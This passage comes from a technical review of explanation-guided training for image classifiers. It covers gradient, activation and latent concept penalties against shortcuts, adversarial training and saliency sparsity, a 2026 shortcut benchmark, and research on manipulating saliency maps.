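| Ordinary | 22.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| RRR | 85.4% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| IBP and RRR | 88.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
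| Largest gradient, random sampling | 88.9% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Largest gradient, search | 89.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Largest gradient, interval bounds | 94.7% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

The version with interval bounds beats RRR on all three datasets. The versions that need less computation are less consistent. Some plant results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points for RRR. RRR does far better with small squares than it did when the decoy filled half the image.

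*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports in an appendix that, when weight decay was kept at its tuned strength, the share of training images with masks made almost no difference to the accuracy of any method that used weight decay. General smoothing may therefore have produced much of the gain credited to the masks in earlier experiments.

Enlarging the region marked by the masks until it covered some of the evidence lowered the new method's accuracy the most. Moving the region elsewhere also lowered accuracy, but shrinking it had little effect.

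### Penalties on activations

A cheaper approach is to penalise the network's activations, the outputs of its units, at the irrelevant locations. This is the targeted activation penalty (TAP) of Zhang and colleagues, who had found that text tags could reappear in deeper layers under RRR. Their loss is

$$\ell + \frac{\lambda}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{a,b} (1-M)^{(l)}_{ab}\, A^{(l)}_{ab} ,$$

where $A^{(l)}_{ab}$ is the sum of all the ReLU outputs at location $(a,b)$ in layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of penalised layers. To fit the mask to a layer, the method first widens the irrelevant region by one pixel on each side, because each unit draws on an area of the image, and then shrinks the mask to the layer's size.

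A ReLU with an output of zero usually also has a slope of zero, so reducing the outputs of the units over a tag to zero also blocks the gradient through them. An ordinary forward pass already computes the activations, so TAP needs no second derivatives. The table gives the resources used to train on batches of 16 images.

| Network | Measure | Ordinary | RRR | RBR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
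| VGG-16 | Steps per second | 12.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 11.8 |
| | Memory (GB) | 4.4 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Steps per second | 38.5 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| | Memory (GB) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | Steps per second | 11.6 | 3.0 | out of memory | 12.0 |
| | Memory (GB) | 4.4 | 9.2 | out of memory | 4.5 |

TAP adds almost no overhead. Zhang and colleagues report overall savings of three quarters of the training time and half the memory compared with RRR and RBR, although the memory saving is smaller on ResNet-18.

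The experiments used chest X-rays with added text tags, which were swapped between healthy and diseased images for testing. TAP performed about as well as training on X-rays without tags in all three networks. RRR still relied on the tags in DenseNet-121, as did RBR in VGG-16. On knee X-rays with a different tag for each grade of arthritis, the older methods, RRR and RBR, remained sensitive to the tags, and TAP was much less so. All three methods worked on Decoy MNIST.

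The comparison may be unfair to RRR, because the search for $\lambda$ stopped at 1, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000. A network can also lower the TAP penalty without changing any prediction, by shrinking its activations and enlarging its output weights to compensate. Unnormalised gradient penalties share this weakness.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the exact masks with masks from a "teacher" network, which they trained on a small set of X-rays without tags. They treated pixels where the teacher's input gradient was low as irrelevant. On the chest X-rays, masks from a teacher trained on 1% of the data worked almost as well as those from a teacher trained on 10%, and the resulting networks outperformed both teachers. With random masks, two of the three networks relied on the tags, which suggests that TAP needs roughly correct masks. The teacher's masks worked less well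 on the knee images, where only DenseNet-121 still performed well, and it remained somewhat sensitive to the tags.

### Smoother networks and clearer maps

Smoothing also changes saliency maps, even without a mask marking the relevant regions. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the input gradient at every pixel to make networks resist adversarial examples. They suspected that noisy saliency maps were a fault of the network itself, and that post-processing only hides it. The penalised networks' maps were smoother and seemed to make more sense, but Ross and Doshi-Velez judged this by eye and made no quantitative claim.

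A small study with 11 participants used images of digits that an attack had altered until a network classified them as a chosen target digit. Participants gave the two most plausible labels for each image. The researchers counted a network's mistake as reasonable if a participant named the target or found the image unrecognisable. On handwritten digits, mistakes were reasonable for 41.8% of the images made to fool the penalised network and 26.0% of those made to fool an ordinary one. On house numbers, the figures were 81.5% and 63.3%. The p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The study also tested altered images, not saliency maps.

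Ross and Doshi-Velez thought that training on adversarial examples, or adversarial training, did not make networks more interpretable in the way gradient penalties did. Later studies found that it does make saliency maps sparser. The findings may differ because Ross and Doshi-Velez used a one-step attack in training, while the later studies used stronger attacks with many steps.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation. If an attack can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, then for small $\varepsilon$ the largest increase in the loss is approximately

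$$\max_{|\delta_d| \le \varepsilon} \sum_d g_d\, \delta_d = \varepsilon \sum_d |g_d| ,$$

where $g$ is the input gradient of the loss. Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute gradients, which favours maps with many values at or near zero. The gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ have the same length, 5, but their absolute sums are 7 and 5, so the penalty prefers the second. If the attack limits the length of the whole change instead, the penalty depends on the length of the gradient and has no such preference.

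Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a variant of adversarial training, as the number of images and units grows and $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Their experiments with deeper networks agree. Training against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel made the gradients sparser, but neither weight decay nor attacks with a limit on the total length of the change did. *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) applies the same relation in reverse, starting from the kind of map wanted, sparse or connected, and designing attacks that lead to it.

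Sparser saliency maps are not necessarily more stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a filter that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Sparsity below is the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels carry most of the saliency. Instability is how much the map changes relative to the network's output when the input changes slightly.

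| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
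| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, but less stable by this measure. They became more stable by another measure, the similarity between the maps of clean and noisy images. Blurring recovered some of the lost stability, though hardly any on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) instead aims for stable maps by steering training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

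Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether a map made them trust the classification. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. When asked which of the three maps was easiest to understand, 58% chose the blurred one, 27% the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one. Participants thus placed more trust in networks that were about 10 percentage points less accurate on the same kinds of images. A test of fidelity on these two datasets found only small differences between the gradient maps, so the extra trust comes more from how the maps look than from how well they describe the networks.

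None of these smoothing methods specifies which evidence is relevant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that a network can have a stable saliency map and still rely on the background. Their method therefore adds one term that matches Grad-CAM heatmaps to a relevance mask and another that keeps the heatmaps stable under attack. They report better accuracy than competing methods on images from unfamiliar sources, with a 16% increase in training time.

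## A 2026 benchmark of changed explanations and changed behaviour

Few of the experiments so far checked whether a penalty changed the saliency map, the accuracy and the evidence used by the same networks. Dembinsky and colleagues measured all three in a benchmark published in November 2026. Penalties on explanations mainly improved the explanations, while training on images without their backgrounds had a larger effect on what the networks relied on.

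### Clothing pasted on photographs

Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures in ten classes, pasted onto a photograph from CIFAR-10. The program that builds the dataset randomly resizes, rotates and positions the item. It also produces an exact relevance mask, with $M = 1$ on the clothing.

The benchmark uses three kinds of shortcut: a coloured patch, a background photograph whose subject is paired with the clothing class, and a colour cast over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images, compared with 10% by chance. One test set has the same match rate as the training images, and another has random shortcuts. A clean version of the dataset has no shortcut.

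The researchers trained a ResNet18 from scratch on 20,000 images per dataset and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The details below are for the ResNet18. The transformer performed better without guidance, so it had less room to improve, but its results supported the same general conclusions.

### The objectives

The four training objectives are adapted from VisFIS, Ying and colleagues' method for visual question answering. For Sufficiency, the network classifies a copy of the image that shows only the clothing on a uniform background of average colour. For Uncertainty, a circle covers the clothing. Invariance is the masked gradient penalty, and Alignment matches the gradient map to the mask. A fifth version combines all four.

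If $G_d$ is the absolute gradient for the correct class at pixel $d$, summed over the colour channels, the Invariance term is

$$\frac{\sum_d (1-M_d)\, G_d}{\sum_d G_d} \;=\; 1 - \frac{\sum_d M_d\, G_d}{\sum_d G_d} .$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the gradient that lies on the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues call this share Importance Mass and also use it as their main plausibility score. Invariance therefore optimises almost exactly the quantity later used to evaluate it. The score differs only in that it is computed on new images and for the predicted class instead of the correct one.

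Sufficiency has a similar advantage on another measure. The researchers measured what a network relies on by subtracting its accuracy on images with only the shortcut from its accuracy on images with only the clothing. The clothing-only test images have the same uniform background as the copies that Sufficiency trains on, so a better score on them is partly a result of training on similar images. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts is the fairest comparison because none of the objectives trains on such images directly.

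### Large changes in the maps, small changes in accuracy

Invariance and Alignment increased the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, while improving the saliency maps only modestly.

Sufficiency helped most with the patches and the backgrounds that matched the class most often. The network can't use the patch in a copy of the image that lacks it, so it has to learn something about the clothing. The gradient penalty leaves the patch in every training image and only discourages a steep response to it.

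Reliance on the shortcut followed a similar pattern. Without guidance, the network relied mainly on the patch at every match rate, but it relied on the background and colour cast mainly when they matched the class most often. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most clearly. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on shortcut-only images, but often lowered it on clothing-only images too. Invariance and Alignment produced smaller, less regular changes.

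Many of the gains came with lower accuracy on test images where the shortcut still worked, as expected when a network stops using a helpful cue. The benefits of the objectives did not add up when they were combined, unlike in the original VisFIS experiments. The researchers tuned the four weights separately, so the combination may perform better if they are tuned jointly.

Viviano and colleagues had already found on X-rays that models with better saliency maps do not necessarily generalise better. The new benchmark adds exact masks and known shortcuts, so poor annotation cannot explain its result. Dembinsky and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it directly.

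### How the researchers chose the penalty weight

For each objective and dataset, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1, with five random seeds each. An appendix describes tuning on the validation set, but the main analyses use the value that gave the highest accuracy on test images with random shortcuts. Someone whose data contain a real shortcut would not have such images, and would probably get less benefit from every objective.

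Picking the best value of $\lambda$ on the test set also inflates the gains. If $\lambda$ had no effect and the five average accuracies differed only by chance, the highest would still be expected to lie about 1.2 standard errors above their true mean. This inflation matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

The range of $\lambda$ may also have been too narrow for the gradient penalty. The Invariance term cannot exceed 1, so at $\lambda = 1$ it adds at most 1 to a classification loss that starts at about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The term was often much smaller than the classification loss, especially for the transformer. The researchers considered the range sufficient because even small values changed the maps and larger ones added little, but a much stronger penalty might still have changed what the network relied on.

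### Why the gains carry over to some explanation methods

Training used only the plain input gradient, but the researchers scored six kinds of explanation. Importance Mass improved in similar ways for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It improved less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which all hide parts of the image and record what happens to the output. (SHAP, like LIME, fits a simple model to the results, but weights the altered images differently.)

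SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 64 slightly noisy copies of an image, so a penalty that flattens the output around an image will also affect SmoothGrad. Occlusion measures the effect of a much larger change to the image. With the marker score $3x^2 - 2x^3$ from the previous section, the gradient is zero when the marker is present, but hiding the marker lowers the score from 1 to 0. A penalty could therefore remove the marker from the gradient map but leave it prominent in the occlusion map.

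Integrated gradients are a less obvious case, because they track how the output changes from a blank image to the real one. But in a ReLU network without biases, fading the whole image towards zero does not switch any unit on or off, so the gradient is the same at every point on the path and integrated gradients reduce to the input times the gradient. Real networks have biases, so this is only an approximation, but it may explain why the two methods respond alike. Hiding one region, by contrast, changes the balance between regions and can switch many units.

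LIME and SHAP were also coarse, dividing each image into about 32 segments. A segment that covers both clothing and background cannot show a shift from one to the other.

### Plausible maps that describe the network less well

To measure fidelity, the researchers replaced pixels in steps of 5%, first in order from most to least important according to the map, then in the reverse order. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after $i$ steps of replacing the most important pixels first, and 0 otherwise. Let $l_i$ be the same for replacing the least important first. The score is a weighted sum of the differences $l_i - m_i$ over all the steps. The first step has a weight of 1, and the weights then shrink with the cube of the share of steps still to come. The score is high if replacing the important pixels changes the answer quickly and replacing the unimportant ones does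 not.

No objective improved this score reliably. Invariance and Alignment raised it for gradient-based explanations in some settings, while Sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and made the model rely more on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods.

The combined objective gave the most revealing result when patches matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy with random shortcuts rose, and both the network's reliance and the explanation maps shifted from the patch to the clothing. These changes all suggested a successful correction, but fidelity still fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation moved further towards the clothing than the network did. The original map had scored well because it correctly highlighted the patch the network was using.

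The fidelity score could also have fallen because even a perfect map scores lower when the evidence covers a larger area. Suppose a network uses only a patch that covers 5% of the image. Removing the patch changes the answer at the first of 20 steps, and a perfect map scores 5.5. If the network instead uses an object that covers 20% of the image and changes its answer once half the object is gone, a perfect map scores 4.5. A switch from a small patch to a larger piece of clothing could therefore lower the score even if the map remained accurate.

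This would not explain the fall with the background shortcut, where the evidence moved from a large area to a smaller one. The researchers treat the score as a measure of sensitivity to one kind of alteration, and call for more work on whether it measures faithfulness.

They also acknowledge that planted shortcuts are simpler than real ones, and that results could differ if training used another kind of explanation. They leave a stricter test for later, in which networks would be trained towards deliberately implausible masks to see how far the map can diverge from the network's behaviour. Researchers studying manipulated explanations have already run similar experiments.

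### Changing a map by changing the image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a barely visible change to an image can give it almost any saliency map. They searched for a change that brought the map close to a chosen target while keeping the network's outputs the same. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat photograph.

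They tried this on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods. The network's classification never changed, and the median change in its output was about 0.001.

The cause is the curvature of the surface formed, in the space of all images, by those that give the same output. The gradient at each image is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient by a large angle without changing the output. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the turn is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. Replacing the ReLUs with smooth units when computing the map reduces the curvature and largely restores the original explanation.

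For a gradient penalty, this means a clean map on one image does not guarantee a clean map on a nearly identical one. It does not show that the penalty produces false maps, because someone altered the image and left the network unchanged.

### Changing a map by changing the network

A closer comparison is with methods that retrain the network. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate the idea with a bank that decides on loans. Its classifier has a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so a gradient map reveals the discrimination. Now the bank adds the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 times their income. The quantity

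$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$$

is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing a single decision. The weights become 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax. A gradient map now suggests that the decision is about money.

The example also shows a weakness of normalised penalties such as Invariance. If the mask marks gender as irrelevant, gender's share of the absolute gradient falls from 90% to 0.06%, although the decisions stay the same. RRR's unnormalised penalty is less vulnerable to this. If it acts on the raw score, it stays at $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

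Images offer many more opportunities for this kind of manipulation. Real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and training fixes the network's output only in that part. Anders and colleagues prove that if the data vary in $d$ directions out of $D$, then for any chosen target map there is another classifier that has the same outputs on all the data and a gradient map that almost matches the target. After rescaling the gradients, the mean squared difference between the two maps is at most $d/D$. If images with 3,072 values varied in only 30 directions, this bound would be about 0.01.

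To find such classifiers in practice, they trained a copy of a network with the loss

$$\sum_n \lVert f(x_n) - \tilde f(x_n) \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_n \lVert h(x_n) - t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the copy, $h$ its saliency map and $t$ the target, a picture of the number 42. On digits, clothing and small colour photographs, the maps of new test images closely resembled the target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One manipulated network was enough to fool plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients. Agreement among gradient methods, like that in Dembinsky and colleagues' benchmark, is therefore weak confirmation that a map is right.

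One remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. In the loan example, this gives the same explanation for both classifiers. For images, those directions have to be estimated first, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small colour photographs.

### Whether an honest penalty can do the same

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained networks with the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared difference between a heatmap and a mask. This closely resembles losses used without intent to deceive, but their masks could mark any region, such as the frame around a photograph. The heatmaps of ImageNet classifiers trained this way highlighted the frame, but accuracy fell by only about 2%. The networks must still have been using the objects,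 because the frame alone could not support such accuracy.

They also took a classifier that relied heavily on race and sex to predict income from census data. After they trained it with a mask that was zero on both features, the map no longer showed them, and accuracy was essentially the same. Heo, Joo and Moon present this as a way to hide bias from a regulator, but a developer who wanted the classifier to ignore race and sex could use the same loss and mask. Unchanged accuracy does not show whether the classifier still uses race and sex, because it might have switched to other features that predict income equally well. To find out, one would have to change race or sex in the data and see whether the predictions change.

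The resemblance is limited because Anders and colleagues force the copy to reproduce the original network's outputs, so it has to keep any shortcut that affects them. Ordinary training with a penalty lets the network drop the shortcut, and sometimes it does, as the recovery on Decoy MNIST showed. Manipulation proves that a network can satisfy a penalty on its map without changing its behaviour, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

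The risk is probably greatest when the shortcut predicts nearly every training label, because ignoring the shortcut then raises the classification loss, while changing only the map barely raises it. The risk should also depend on how the shortcut varies. If its brightness changes gradually from image to image, the network's outputs on those images largely determine the slope in that direction. If the shortcut is only ever present or absent, there are no images in between, and the slope is much less constrained. If Invariance uses the gradient of the correct class's logit, as the benchmark's evaluation does for the predicted class, the network can also change the map alone through the single-logit loophole.

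### A colour cast has no outline

A network can satisfy the penalty and still use the colour cast as a shortcut, because the colour covers the clothing as well as the background and the network can detect it from pixels inside the mask. The map then lies entirely on the clothing, as it should, but the prediction depends on the colour. Sufficiency has the same problem, because the clothing keeps its colour when the background is removed. The gains from sufficiency were much weaker for the colour cast than for patches.

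No other mask would help, because setting $M = 0$ wherever the colour appears would mark the whole image as irrelevant. Researchers have therefore moved the gradient penalty inside the network, where a colour cast might correspond to a direction in activation space even though it isn't confined to one region of the image.

### Penalising a concept direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, split a trained network into an early part, which turns an image into a list of activations $a$, and a late part, which turns the activations into class scores. A shortcut then corresponds to a direction $h$ in the space of activations. The penalty on an output $s$ is

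$$\lambda\, \big(\nabla_a s \cdot h\big)^2 ,$$

the squared rate at which the output changes when the activations move along $h$. Finding $h$ takes a label for each image saying whether it contains the shortcut, but no mask. During training the early part stays fixed, since $h$ would otherwise lose its meaning.

The usual way to find such a direction is to train a linear classifier to separate images with and without the shortcut. This can give the wrong direction. Suppose the shortcut adds 1 to the first of two activations, and both activations contain the same random noise. The true direction is $(1, 0)$. But subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise, so the best classifier uses $(1, -1)$. A network with gradient $(1, 1)$ would then have a penalty of $(1 - 1)^2 = 0$, even though the shortcut raises its output by 1.

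Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between each activation and the shortcut label, in effect the difference between the average activations with and without the shortcut. In the example, this gives $(1, 0)$. They checked the directions by adding known shortcuts to images and recording how the activations changed. For one network, VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the direction found and the average change was over 0.9 for their method and below 0.6 for the linear classifiers.

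Penalising the sum of all class scores would miss a shortcut that raises one score by 2 and lowers another by 2, because the sum does not change. The method therefore gives each score a random sign for every image before adding them. On average over the signs, the squared sensitivity of this sum equals the sum of the scores' squared sensitivities, so opposite effects cannot cancel. The penalty can also target a single class. For example, a network could stop using timestamps to recognise a fish but continue using similar patterns to recognise digital clocks.

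Two of the shortcuts in the experiments had no specific location in the image. In X-rays of children's hands, the researchers brightened some images from one age group. In skin photographs, they hid a text message in the least significant bits of the pixel values of some melanoma images, a barely visible change. The table gives accuracy on test images that all contain the shortcut.

| Network | Brightness: no penalty | RRR | Latent penalty | Hidden message: no penalty | RRR | Latent penalty |
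|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 46.3% | 47.9% | 74.2% | 56.8% | 61.1% | 71.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3% | 49.6% | 70.3% | 62.9% | 68.7% | 75.6% |

RRR had no useful mask here, so the researchers applied it to the whole image. Its poor results therefore reflect the lack of a location for the shortcut and don't show how RRR performs with a good mask. The latent penalty brought gains but reduced accuracy on images without the shortcut. The drop was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points with the hidden message. With brightness, it was 4.0 points for ResNet-18 and close to zero for the others. Such a drop can occur when the direction also encodes useful information.

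### Equal maps, unequal accuracy

A third shortcut, a timestamp added to photographs of one kind of fish, does occupy a particular part of the image, so both penalties could target it properly and Dreyer and colleagues could measure how much of the explanation fell on it. They measured this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which neither penalty trains directly.

| Network | Training | Relevance on the timestamp | Accuracy with the timestamp |
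|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | No penalty | 19.6% | 43.5% |
| | RRR | 6.8% | 49.6% |
| | Latent penalty | 8.7% | 62.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No penalty | 18.6% | 53.2% |
| | RRR | 13.2% | 59.1% |
| | Latent penalty | 13.2% | 70.8% |

In VGG-16, RRR removed about two thirds of the relevance on the timestamp but recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy (accuracy without timestamps was 68.7%). In EfficientNet-B0, the two penalties left the same relevance on the timestamp, but their accuracies differed by almost 12 points. These results, from ordinary photographs and a different measure of relevance, support Dembinsky and colleagues' suggestion that a map can change more than the network does.

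The latent penalty also takes less compute than RRR, because the extra backward pass stops at the chosen layer. On VGG-16 it added about 20% to the training time, compared with 73% for RRR. On EfficientNet-B0, RRR took up to 13 times as long as ordinary training.

It is no easier to tune. The researchers used validation images to choose $\lambda$ from values up to $10^{12}$, and the best reached $5 \times 10^{11}$. Accuracy with the shortcut rose as $\lambda$ increased, then fell when the penalty became too strong. They also tried differentiating the sum of log-probabilities, as RRR does. This worked well for the hand X-rays but failed to remove the timestamp shortcut. Differentiating class scores gave more stable results overall.

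A simpler alternative is to remove the shortcut's direction from the activations after training. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that this can cause "collateral damage" on images without the shortcut. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, removing the direction reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on ordinary skin photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%, while the latent penalty reduced it to 78.7%.

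Both approaches require someone to know about the shortcut and label examples of it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes a way to find the direction without such labels. The method breaks the activations into candidate concepts and examines how each would change if a training step corrected the network's mistakes. A shortcut tends to become more active when the step corrects a missed case of a class and less active when it corrects a false alarm. Concepts that belong to the class change more evenly.

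### Penalising dimensions that predict the label too well

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) presents SITAR, another method that doesn't need shortcut labels. SITAR trains a classifier together with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. An extra term in the autoencoder's loss encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as colour or slant. SITAR treats the numbers that correlate most strongly with the class label as likely shortcuts.

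If $v_j$ is the absolute correlation between number $z_j$ and the label, SITAR adds random noise to $z_j$ with standard deviation $\alpha v_j$. It then trains the classifier to give the right answer despite the noise and to keep its output close to the output without noise. For a linear classifier with weights $w_j$, the average squared change in the output is exactly

$$\alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2\, w_j^2 .$$

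This is the masked gradient penalty with $v_j^2$ in place of $1 - M_j$. For other classifiers, Pal and colleagues show that small noise gives a similar gradient penalty plus a curvature term.

In the first test, networks had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no network could exceed about 75% by using shape. When colour matched the label in every training image, an ordinary network scored 0% on test images with reversed colours, while SITAR scored 70.3%. Adding equal noise to every dimension did not help, which is good evidence that targeting particular dimensions mattered. SITAR failed when the autoencoder mixed colour and shape in the same dimensions.

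The wrong labels made this test easier for SITAR. In the standard version, colour matches the label 90% of the time and shape 75%, so their correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.5. If the relevant feature were the better predictor, SITAR would penalise it more strongly than the shortcut.

Even when the shortcut predicts better, the penalty still restrains the relevant feature. In the two-feature model of lung and marker, the marker's correlation with the label is 1 and the lung's is about 0.71, so the squared values are 1 and 0.5. The best weights then satisfy

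$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 0.5\lambda} ,$$

which never exceeds 2. However strong the penalty, the model relies on the marker at least half as much as on the lung. With a perfect mask, the ratio could grow without limit.

The results on more realistic images vary accordingly. The first two rows in the table come from networks that never saw an exception to the shortcut in training. The next two come from networks trained on standard training sets. For Waterbirds, the method operated on features from a pretrained ResNet-50.

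| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, no exceptions | worst-group accuracy | 27.5% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, no exceptions | worst-group accuracy | 23.9% | 31.0% |
| Waterbirds, pretrained features | worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 87.3% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | accuracy at new hospitals | 81.6% | 83.3% |

Pal and colleagues attribute the weak result on Waterbirds to the difficulty of separating the bird from a complex background. The much better result with pretrained features is not a fair test of that explanation, because in that experiment the training data included some birds on the unusual background, and the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

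The tissue slides come closest to having a real shortcut that is not confined to one region. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which changes the appearance of the whole slide. SITAR's average was 1.6 points higher than that of ordinary training, but its results had a reported spread of 2.1 points, so the improvement may be due to chance.
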